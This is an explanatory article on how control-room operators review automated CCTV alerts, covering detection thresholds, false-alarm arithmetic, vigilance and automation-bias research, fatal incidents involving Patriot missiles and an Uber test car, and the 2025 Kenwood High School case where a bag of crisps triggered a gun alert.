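# Human oversight of automated surveillance alerts in control rooms

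## What does a control-room operator do when software raises the alert?

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) systems send pictures from cameras in streets, stations, airports, shops and factories to a control room, where staff watch them, record them and call for help when something goes wrong. For most of CCTV's history, a person had to notice the event. Many systems now include software that analyses the pictures as they arrive and displays a message, called an alert, on a console when part of a picture resembles an event of interest, such as someone climbing a fence, a bag alone on a platform or a gun. The operator is the person in the control room who checks the alert and decides what happens next. Human oversight here means that the operator makes this decision before guards or police act on the alert.

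Control rooms still need operators when software raises the alerts. In *See No Evil*, a review of the psychology of the job, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues (2017) concluded that such software can add to what an operator does without replacing the role. Automated systems miss events and raise false alerts, and somebody has to judge how much even a correct alert matters. Computer vision has improved a good deal since 2017, but in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026) still expect people to stay in the control room, partly because someone must be accountable for a security decision.

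### From camera to dispatch

A gun alert at a railway station starts with video, which consists of still pictures called frames. A detector, a program that has learned from labelled images, examines the frames one after another. Where part of a frame resembles a gun, the detector outputs its position and a score, usually between 0 and 1, that measures its resemblance to the training images. Nobody can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the gun is real without first comparing scores with outcomes at that site.

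The system alerts the operator only when the score passes a threshold. If the organisation sets the threshold at 0.8, an object that scores 0.81 produces a message on the console, but the operator is not told about one that scores 0.79. A system may also require, for instance, that the score stay above the threshold for several consecutive frames, so that one odd shadow does not set off an alert.

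The alert arrives with the name of the camera, the time and usually a keyframe, a still image of the moment that triggered it. Some consoles add a clip or a reasoning trail, which is a record or written account of the steps behind the alert. The operator then cross-checks the alert against the live picture, the recording or the view from a neighbouring camera. In a trade article, Jones (2020), the chief executive of a remote-monitoring company, writes that the operator has to establish what moved and what caused it, with no one on hand to supply extra detail, and that this judgement can decide how many police officers or guards go to the scene. Jones has a service to sell, but the point about staffing is fair, because a wrong call occupies people whom another incident may need.

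At the confirmation step, the operator must confirm or cancel the alert before the response can start. If the operator confirms it, the control room calls the police, sends a guard or locks a door; otherwise the alert closes without a response. Designers also have to decide what happens when the operator does not answer because they are on the telephone or busy with an earlier alert. The system can hold the alert, pass it to a supervisor or forward it straight to the responders. Forwarding it straight to the responders removes the human check when the room is busiest.

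The last stage is the log, which should record the score, the camera, the time, the operator's decision and what the responders found. The log covers only detections that crossed the alert threshold, so a gun that scored too low leaves no entry. If the operator cancels an alert for a real gun, the entry looks like a false alarm unless somebody checks the footage.

### Watching live screens instead

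Without alerts, the operator has to find the event among the screens. Hodgetts and colleagues cite field studies in which operators faced up to 50 screens at once and a single operator could be responsible for up to 175 cameras. In laboratory experiments, performance declines with as few as four scenes to watch. At the Quebec City airport, where Marois and colleagues tried out a gaze-tracking aid, the video wall showed 60 cameras, and the operators also answered calls from the field, wrote security reports and coordinated staff. One operator said they tended to look at the cameras less when they had a lot of other computer work. Events that call for action are also rare. Marois and colleagues cite a report that an operator in a local police station meets a critical incident about once every four days.

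Psychologists have studied this sort of watching since 1943. That year, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. People detect less the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's two-hour task, the decline was clearest after 30 minutes. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that later researchers found it after as little as five minutes in some tasks.

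Studies of people watching video are more useful here than studies of people watching radar. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, showed a 90-minute video to 42 working CCTV operators and 31 novices. Donald's thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, gives the details. The footage, part real and part acted, came from a diamond processing plant. It showed workers sweeping, hosing down floors and inspecting machines. Eighteen times, someone did one of four things associated with theft: picking an object up, kicking it, flicking it away with a broom, or swivelling a foot to grind it into the sole of a shoe.

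Donald split the operators into "generalists", who worked in control rooms that relied largely on alarms, and "specialists", who worked in rooms where staff actively searched live pictures. The table gives the average number of thefts each group detected and the average number of false reports per person.

| Group | First 30 minutes | Second 30 minutes | Third 30 minutes | Total, out of 18 | False reports |
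|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (31) | 3.10 | 2.10 | 2.48 | 7.68 | 6.71 |
| Generalists (13) | 3.46 | 2.15 | 2.38 | 8.00 | 20.77 |
| Specialists (29) | 3.52 | 3.17 | 4.14 | 10.83 | 13.52 |

Overall, the 73 participants caught half of the target behaviours. Novices' and generalists' detections fell by about a third after the first half hour and did not recover. Specialists held steady for an hour and then improved, perhaps because they could see the clock and made an extra effort near the end, as Donald suggests of the operators generally. Experienced searchers therefore seem able to avoid the decline for at least 90 minutes.

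The generalists' results complicate any plan to replace live watching with alerts. Generalists answered alarms as their daily work, yet they detected hardly more than students did and made three times as many false reports. The true difference in false reports is probably larger, because Donald had already excluded operators with excessive false alarms, about two thirds of whom were generalists. Working with alarms may not be the cause, though. The generalists also had about half as much CCTV experience as the specialists and less training in surveillance skills, and there were only 13 of them.

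How much an operator's attention fades depends on image quality as well as on the operator. Parasuraman and Galster (2013), in *Sensing, assessing, and augmenting threat detection*, describe an experiment in which people watched short videos of a hand reaching for either a gun or a hairdryer and reported the rare cases in which the hand took the gun to fire it in a particular direction. Over 22 minutes, the hit rate did not fall when the images were clear, but it fell significantly when the experimenters degraded them. The degraded images are closer to what an operator sees from a camera at night or in rain.

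People can also miss an event while they are looking straight at it. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people, including 84 infantry personnel with CCTV experience, to describe anything suspicious in footage of an alley. During a scuffle and an apparent drug deal, a woman walked in behind the others, put down a parcel, looked into the camera and left. Other participants saw the same woman dressed as a pirate, with a parrot on her shoulder. She was in view for nine seconds. About 55% missed the parcel and 79% missed the pirate, and participants with CCTV experience were no less likely to miss them.

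In a pilot test of the same clips, all 20 people who knew beforehand what to look for saw it. This is the best argument for alerts, which show the operator where to look and what to look for. But the operator's attention then goes to whatever the software picked out, and they can miss events elsewhere in the picture, as the drug deal in the alley shows.

### How many alerts are real

An operator who works from alerts sorts through a queue of possible events instead of searching for a rare one. How hard this is depends mostly on how many of the alerts are true, which is difficult to judge by intuition.

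The detector's hit rate, h, is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless events that do. The same measures apply to people. In *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection*, Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008) used this framework, known as signal detection, to assess CCTV operators on footage of concealed and unconcealed guns. The project record for UKRI's *MEDUSA Multi Environment Deployable Universal Software Application*, a British attempt to automate the task, reports an algorithm's hit rates and false alarms on mock footage.

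Neither measure answers the operator's own question, which is whether this alert is a real one. The answer to that is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on a third quantity, p, the share of all sightings that are real events. (A sighting here is one object or person that the detector scores.) Out of N sightings, Np are real and produce hNp alerts, while N(1 − p) are harmless and produce fN(1 − p) alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts, N drops out:

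PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

In an invented example, a detector scores one million sightings, of which one is a real gun. It detects 95% of guns and raises a false alarm for only 1 in 10,000 harmless objects. The operator still receives about 100 false alerts and, on average, 0.95 true ones. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 0.95 / 100.95, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 in every 100 alerts are for harmless objects such as umbrellas, telephones and drills.

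The same calculation applies beyond cameras. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that analysts who defend computer networks also investigate alerts one at a time, and that most of those alerts are false.

Suppose next that a good operator confirms 95% of true alerts and only 2% of false ones, and makes errors that are independent of the detector's. The operator then confirms two of the 100 false alerts and about 0.90 of the 0.95 true ones. Even then, only about 31% of the confirmed alerts that guards respond to are real (0.90 / 2.90).

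Before any check, the odds that a given sighting is a gun are about 1 to a million. An alert from the detector multiplies those odds by h/f, or 9,500, to about 1 to 105. The operator's confirmation multiplies them again by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, to about 9 to 20. Guns are so rare among sightings that even after two strong checks, an alert is still more likely to be false than real. To reach even odds, this operator would have to pass fewer than 1 in 110 false alerts, instead of 1 in 50.

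The check is still useful because it cancels 98 needless callouts per million sightings. Whether three callouts for each gun is tolerable depends on what the responders do when they arrive. A guard who walks over to look does little harm, but armed officers who expect a gunman can do serious harm. The rate also depends on the site as much as on the product. If the same station had one gun in ten million sightings, only about 4% of the alerts confirmed with the same detector and operator would be real. A customer should therefore not expect the PPV that a vendor measured at another site.

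It is optimistic to assume that the operator's errors are independent of the software's. The 100 false alerts are among the most gun-like of a million objects, and an object that looks enough like a gun to mislead software may well mislead a person. Parasuraman and Galster report that, in the experiment with the gun and the hairdryer, people raised false alarms more often for a near miss, in which a hand took the gun only to move it, than for a hand that used the hairdryer. If the operator confirmed 10% of the false alerts instead of 2%, the share of confirmed alerts that are real would drop from 31% to about 8%. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, could also lower this share.

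Operators can also miss more real guns when few alerts are true. Näsholm and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched simulated luggage for target items. They missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. A queue with a PPV of 0.9% has nearly the same proportion of targets as the one-in-a-hundred condition. Searching a bag is a different task from checking an alert, so the 30% miss rate may not apply. If it did, the operator would confirm 70% of true alerts instead of 95%, and the software and the operator together would miss about a third of all guns.

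### Moving the threshold

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alerts, but the detector then misses more real guns, perhaps those half hidden under a coat or far from the camera. Lowering the threshold catches some of those guns but gives the operator more alerts to review. The next table continues the invented example, with one gun in a million sightings, the same operator throughout, and two minutes to review each alert.

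| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alerts | PPV | Confirmed alerts that are real | Chance that a real gun is confirmed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.1% | 4% | 94% | 33 hours |
| Middle | 0.95 | 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 0.9% | 31% | 90% | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| Higher | 0.80 | 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 7% | 79% | 76% | 22 minutes |

With the higher threshold, most callouts are justified, but about one gun in four gets past both stages. The lower threshold reduces this to one in 17, but the operator has a thousand alerts to read and the guards go out about twenty times for nothing. The right setting depends on how an organisation weighs a missed gun against a false callout. Whoever is accountable for the consequences should make that choice deliberately, rather than accept the software's default without considering it.

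The table also assumes that the operator performs equally well in all three rows, which is doubtful. An operator who reads a thousand alerts, about 999 of them false, is again in much the same position as Mackworth's radar operators.

At two minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts from a station that produces a million sightings a day would take a little under half of one eight-hour shift at the middle setting. Ten such stations feeding a single control room would generate nearly 34 hours of review a day, enough to occupy an average of 1.4 people around the clock.

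Average workload also doesn't show how long alerts wait. At two minutes each, one operator can clear at most 30 alerts an hour. If 15 arrive in an hour at random moments, standard queueing arithmetic gives an average wait of one minute before the operator opens an alert. At 27 an hour, the operator still has six minutes free on average, but the average wait is nine minutes because alerts come in bunches and the backlog clears slowly. A nine-minute wait may not matter for an abandoned bicycle, but it is far too long for a gun, and the operator's natural response is to hurry. Cutting each review to one minute reduces the average wait at 27 alerts an hour to about 25 seconds, but it also halves the time for the cross-check, and an operator who confirmed 2% of false alerts when unhurried may confirm many more when rushed.

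## Why do operators follow a wrong alert, or ignore a right one?

An operator can confirm a false gun alert even when a neighbouring camera plainly shows an umbrella. The operator reads "gun" in the message, sees something long and dark in a man's hand in the keyframe, and confirms the alert without opening the other view. Psychologists attribute such mistakes to automation bias.

An alert draws the operator's attention to one camera and one object. Because it also supplies an answer, the operator looks at less of the other information than they would need to work out the situation unaided. Experiments with simulated process plants suggest three ways the operator may then fail to catch a wrong answer. They may skip part of the cross-check, see the contradictory data but discount it, or look at the data without taking it in, much as people looked at the alley footage without noticing the parcel.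 A second camera view that opens automatically would help an operator who skips the check, but probably not one who looks at the data without taking it in.

Operators make a commission error when they act on a wrong alert, and an omission error when they miss an event because no alert came. Automation bias can produce both, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The review distinguishes this bias from complacency, which is a failure to monitor or check an automated system enough. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. It leads to visible mistakes only when an alert is wrong or missing, and by then the operator may have gone weeks without checking one properly.

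### An experiment with an imperfect aid

The best-known test of automation bias is a simulated flight task. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer monitoring the instruments with people who did not. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red.

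Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Anyone who doubted an instruction could therefore check it on the same screen.

The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. Skitka does not report the unaided group's score on the wrong-instruction events, but subtraction from the total gives it.

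| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

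Over all 100 events in the experiment, the aided group did better than the unaided group by about five, because the aid helped with many ordinary events and hurt performance on a few. People often cite the experiment as showing that automation made performance worse, which is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided participants did better, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about cockpit design.

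Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Each correct message added about 0.13 correct responses, while each wrong instruction removed about 0.65 and each silence about 0.38. If people reacted the same way at every level of reliability, the benefit would disappear once the aid gave wrong instructions on about 10% of events and stayed silent on another 10%. People do adjust, so this is only a rough guide. Still, the hypothetical station detector from the previous section is wrong in 99 of every 100 alerts, and an operator who followed it as these students followed their aid would repeatedly send guards to false alarms.

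The students underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it gave a correct instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They were undergraduates earning course credit, with nothing at stake in a crash, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a control room.

### Telling people to check, and letting them see failures

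The natural response is to tell operators to verify every alert. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned in training that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

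Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member had a measurable effect. Students who were required to verify instructions followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, which was not reliably different from the 3.84 among students who could verify but did not have to. Students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, a real improvement but still more than two in five. None of the training reduced omission errors.

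Operators may learn more from experiencing alarm failures than from being told about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced alarms that failed to sound, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. The first group watched the plant more closely afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the system's diagnoses as much as before and made as many commission errors.

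In a related experiment from the same laboratory in 2008, also with 24 people, trainees saw wrong diagnoses instead. They then checked more of the data behind each diagnosis, though still not all of it. People seem to learn to distrust the specific thing they have seen fail. A control room that wants its operators to catch false gun alerts should include false gun alerts in their training, because practice with missed alerts may not help.

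*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is probably right, although the experiments above show some reduction. Those experiments were small, used newcomers to the task, and measured the effect soon after training.

### When most alarms are false

Operators who see many false alarms can become slow to answer alerts, or ignore them altogether. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people took longer to respond when a smaller share of the warnings were true (a lower positive predictive value, or PPV).

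People also leave some alarms unanswered. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 70% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 70% of the time, while a person who answers a random 70% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and misses 30% of the true ones. At the invented station, where the PPV is 0.9%, matching would mean answering about one alert in 111, so operators would ignore nearly every alert for a real gun.

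*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) examined whether people answer fewer alarms because they distrust the system. Its 56 participants ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. Each participant worked with a PPV (the share of alarms that are true) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and could not check whether an alarm was true. Participants with a PPV of 70% or 90% answered more than nine alarms in ten. At lower PPVs, the share they answered was close to the share they believed to be true.

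How often participants answered alarms depended directly on how reliable they thought the alarms were. Their trust in the system did not explain it. They expressed the least trust in the system whose alarms were right half the time (a PPV of 50%), which was the hardest to predict, and more trust in the system whose alarms were usually wrong. A manager who surveys operators about their trust in a product may therefore learn little about how they respond to its alarms.

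Unlike these participants, control-room operators usually have footage to look at. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found that when people can check an alarm against other data, they mostly do so instead of ignoring it, even if the PPV is low. That is a good reason to give the operator the footage along with the alert, provided there is time to watch it.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

An operator can respond well to alerts but badly to their absence, or the other way round. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, therefore distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alert as if the event were real, from reliance, which is staying passive when there is no alert. *Conceptual issues study dynamic hazard warnings* gives the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on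 the light by carrying on as normal while it is off.

Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance to omission errors. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer cite several experiments in which false alarms reduced compliance, as one would expect, but also reliance, while missed events reduced only reliance. An operator who gets fifty false alerts in a shift may conclude that the software is bad in general and start watching the screens as well, which uses up the time the alerts were meant to save.

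Engineers usually accept many false alarms to miss few real events, and these findings suggest that they can accept too many. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, while systems that missed more events hurt performance. That ratio is also far lower than the one at the invented station, where the detector produces about 2,000 false alerts for every gun it misses.

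Operators rely on a system more as it improves. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which a system caught 87%, 98% or 99.7% of failures. The more reliable the system was, the fewer of its misses people noticed and the longer they took to notice them. However, several other experiments found that people adapt to a system's reliability nearly as well as they should.

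A more reliable aid may make the combination of person and aid safer, even where people become less watchful. If an aid misses 13 events in 100 and a watchful person catches half of those, six or seven get through. With a better aid that misses two, only two get through even if the person catches neither. Onnasch and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which people and automation together detected more as the automation became more reliable, but did worse than people working alone when its reliability was below about 70%.

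Onnasch and colleagues tested this themselves with 65 students and an alarm system that missed events but never raised a false alarm. Every group with alarms did better at the monitoring task than the group without them, including the group whose system caught only about 69% of events. However, that group had to give the monitoring task extra attention and did worse on another task. In a control room, the other task might be answering the telephone.

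### Two fatal failures in other monitoring jobs

Investigators have examined both kinds of error after fatal incidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the Tornado's two crew and the F/A-18's pilot. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired on it.

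This was in a sense a commission error, but the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had little to check the classification against. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered threats worldwide, not just those expected in Iraq. The crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

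A 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software, and recommended giving crews more control. It also noted that some 41,000 aircraft sorties and about 60 Patriot units had created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The crew did show automation bias by relying too much on the classification, but most of the causes lay elsewhere. The army had trained them to rely on it and had sent them out without the means to question it.

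The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was closer to an omission error. An Uber test car, driving itself under a human driver's supervision, struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her previous path each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

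The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, and it gave the driver no warning during that second. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The driver had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

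The Safety Board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. The driver's reliance on the car was serious, and hard to excuse when she had her phone in her hand. But Uber had built a system that needed her to notice every hazard unprompted, and then gave her hours of driving in which almost nothing happened. A control room operator is in the same position when expected to catch whatever the software misses while also answering telephones.

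### When relying on the aid makes sense

Some of what psychologists call bias may be a reasonable use of limited attention. Checking takes time, and nobody can check everything. Let q be the chance that an alert is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals this, L the loss from acting on a wrong alert, and C the cost of the check, all in comparable units. A check is worth making when

q × d × L > C

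In Skitka's first experiment, about 6% of the aid's messages were wrong. If checking caught every error, it was worthwhile only when a wrong response mattered more than about 16 times as much as the effort of checking. A student who cared mostly about the joystick task might reasonably have checked less often.

The same argument leads to very different advice for surveillance alerts. At the invented station, q is about 0.99, so almost any callout more burdensome than the check justifies checking first. An operator who confirms such alerts without checking cannot justify this by saying the system is usually right. Relying on the absence of an alert is much easier to defend. The detector misses 0.05 guns per million sightings, so the chance that a person it has not flagged is carrying a visible gun is about 1 in 20 million. An operator who stops scanning those people may be using their time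 well, even if they look complacent, as long as the detector's hit rate really is 95%.

There is decent evidence that people weigh such things. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants adjusted to the reliability they had experienced, and in Skitka's experiment, the students who expected more failures made fewer errors. But neither result shows that people get the balance right. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants earned 2 points for each correct response to a container and lost 2 for each wrong one. With a PPV of 30%, ignoring every alarm would have earned an average of 0.8 points per alarm, while answering 30% of them at random earned 0.32. The participants adapted to the second rule, which earned them less money.

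Wiczorek and Meyer found that the way a task is described can affect how often people check an automated cue. Their 72 students searched blurred images for a target with the help of a cue, and could give up 2 points for a second look. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Everyone had the same task and scoring, but half of the students believed they were screening for cancer and half that they were sorting tissue. When the system was prone to false alarms, the cancer group took the second look far more often. Someone trying only to maximize their score would have ignored the description, although it is reasonable to take more care when a task sounds medical.

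Warnings that carry no information are a cleaner test, because people gain nothing by following them. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, people kept responding to such warnings throughout the experiment, even as their overall performance improved. The warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information people were judging. This is worrying for consoles that draw a red box around a suspected gun, since the operator can't look at the object without also seeing the warning.

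People also misjudge when an aid is better than they are. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones with an aid that was either more or less accurate than they were. They used the better aid too little and sometimes used the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right led them to use the better aid more, but did not stop them from using the worse one. Control-room operators seldom get this feedback, because they seldom hear what the guard found.

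The strongest evidence against the rational account comes from people who look at the contradictory data and follow the wrong advice anyway. They have already checked the data, so saving attention cannot explain the error. The results from Skitka's students are inconclusive because nobody recorded where they looked. But if the students were saving attention by not checking the gauges, they gained little from it, since they did no better at the joystick task than the unaided group and found the work just as hard.

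## What has happened when people reviewed real alerts?

In the laboratory experiments, the same person received the alert, checked it and acted on it. Real organisations often divide these jobs, so someone can still act on a false alert after a reviewer has correctly dismissed it. On 20 October 2025, police officers handcuffed four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a bag of crisps triggered an alert. Three reviewers had cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

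### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the official procedure, in which trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, the department calls the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness".

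Omnilert also has its own monitoring team, which looked at the Kenwood image first. Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with friends after football practice and had been eating crisps. A company spokesman told The Banner that the image closely resembled a gun being held, so the team verified it and sent it to the district within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*).

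The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a police liaison officer reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. According to the students' legal complaint, officers were on their way at 7:21. The first arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

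The software's alert was unconfirmed and the reviewers had found it to be false, but by then the message had changed, and the officers heard about a person with a weapon. At least six police cars came. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint, according to which several officers had their guns drawn as they ran towards the boys.

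Omnilert's team checked the alert first and made the same mistake as its software, as one might expect when an object looks like a gun. The company maintained that most people would still see a gun in the picture even knowing that there was none. Police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. Outsiders can't judge how hard the decision was because Omnilert, citing its privacy policy, has not published the picture, but the district's reviewers, who checked second, got it right in about two minutes.

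### Fifteen recipients

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on the case in November 2025. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Only a few of them were responsible for deciding whether it was real.

The principal received the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image on her phone. The inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on the student's hand this way could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

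The principal looked closely at the evidence, and doing so may have kept her from noticing the most important fact, that trained reviewers had already assessed and closed the alert. A sharper image might have helped her recognise the crisps, but it would not have shown her that the alert was closed.

The confirmation step also controlled only one route to the police. Once the reviewers had cancelled the alert, Omnilert took no further action, but the principal could still telephone the resource officer or the precinct without the safety department's approval. Anyone who audited only the software's log would find a false alert that the reviewers had cancelled promptly.

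Sending an alert to more people creates more chances for this kind of error. If the three reviewers were among the 15 recipients, 12 other people received an alert that they were not supposed to act on. If the district sent 5,000 such alerts, each to 12 such people, there would be 60,000 opportunities for someone to act on a cancelled alert, and a mistake rate of 1 in 60,000 would produce one incident like Kenwood on average. The 5,000 figure is invented, but the inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023.

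Sending alerts to many people can be a safeguard. Reviewers may one day cancel an alert for a real gun, and a principal who recognises the gun could then save lives by calling the police. Forbidding principals to call would remove that protection. It would be better to show the alert's current status to everyone who sees the image, and to give anyone who disagrees with a cancellation a quick way to reach the reviewers. The next section describes how a console could do this.

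The police had their own communication problem. Ten of the recipients worked for the police department, and a police officer had taken part in the cancellation, yet the precinct still sent patrol cars. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once law enforcement is involved. A cancellation may therefore come too late unless it reaches the dispatcher and the officers in the cars.

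Allen is Black, and the family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender, and that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. That reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because a detector that is never given anyone's race can still produce more false alerts for some groups than for others. Comparing false alarm rates across groups would show whether this one does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, and showing that the detector is fair would not settle that question.

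### The district's response and the lawsuit

The district at first told reporters that the principal had followed protocol. It later clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security staff. In an update on 28 October, it promised reminders about Omnilert in annual safety training and said the police would remind school resource officers about after-hours procedures. By the time the inspector general reported, the district had retrained all administrators and its police partners, and it agreed to adopt the recommendations.

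The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to prove this, and investigators found that nobody had received individual training.

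Training could well help with part of this, since learning whom to call is easier than learning to resist a convincing wrong answer. But people forget reminders, and a principal may have to review an image months after the training. The change of format seems more promising, provided the app displays a cancellation where someone studying the image can't miss it.

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued in Baltimore County Circuit Court. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) lists Omnilert, the school system and the county among the defendants. The students' claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools using Omnilert until training and protocols improve. No court has ruled on the claims.

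The complaint adds details that the official accounts lack. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports the allegation that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. If so, the rating may have made a poor guess look strong, since a detector's score is not the probability that a gun is real. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot would have shown the picture but not any later change in the alert's status.

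Accounts differ on how the principal came to make the report. In WMAR-2 News's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer said she overrode the cancellation and questioned whether she had the authority to do so. According to the inspector general, she had not noticed it. The district needed clearer rules about who decides if she overrode the cancellation, or a better way of showing it to her if she never saw it. In either case, her call could send police to the school regardless of what the reviewers had decided.

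The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If so, they missed the last chance to check the alert. According to the complaint, one officer said after the search, "It's the Omnilert", which suggests that the police already knew about the system's false alarms.

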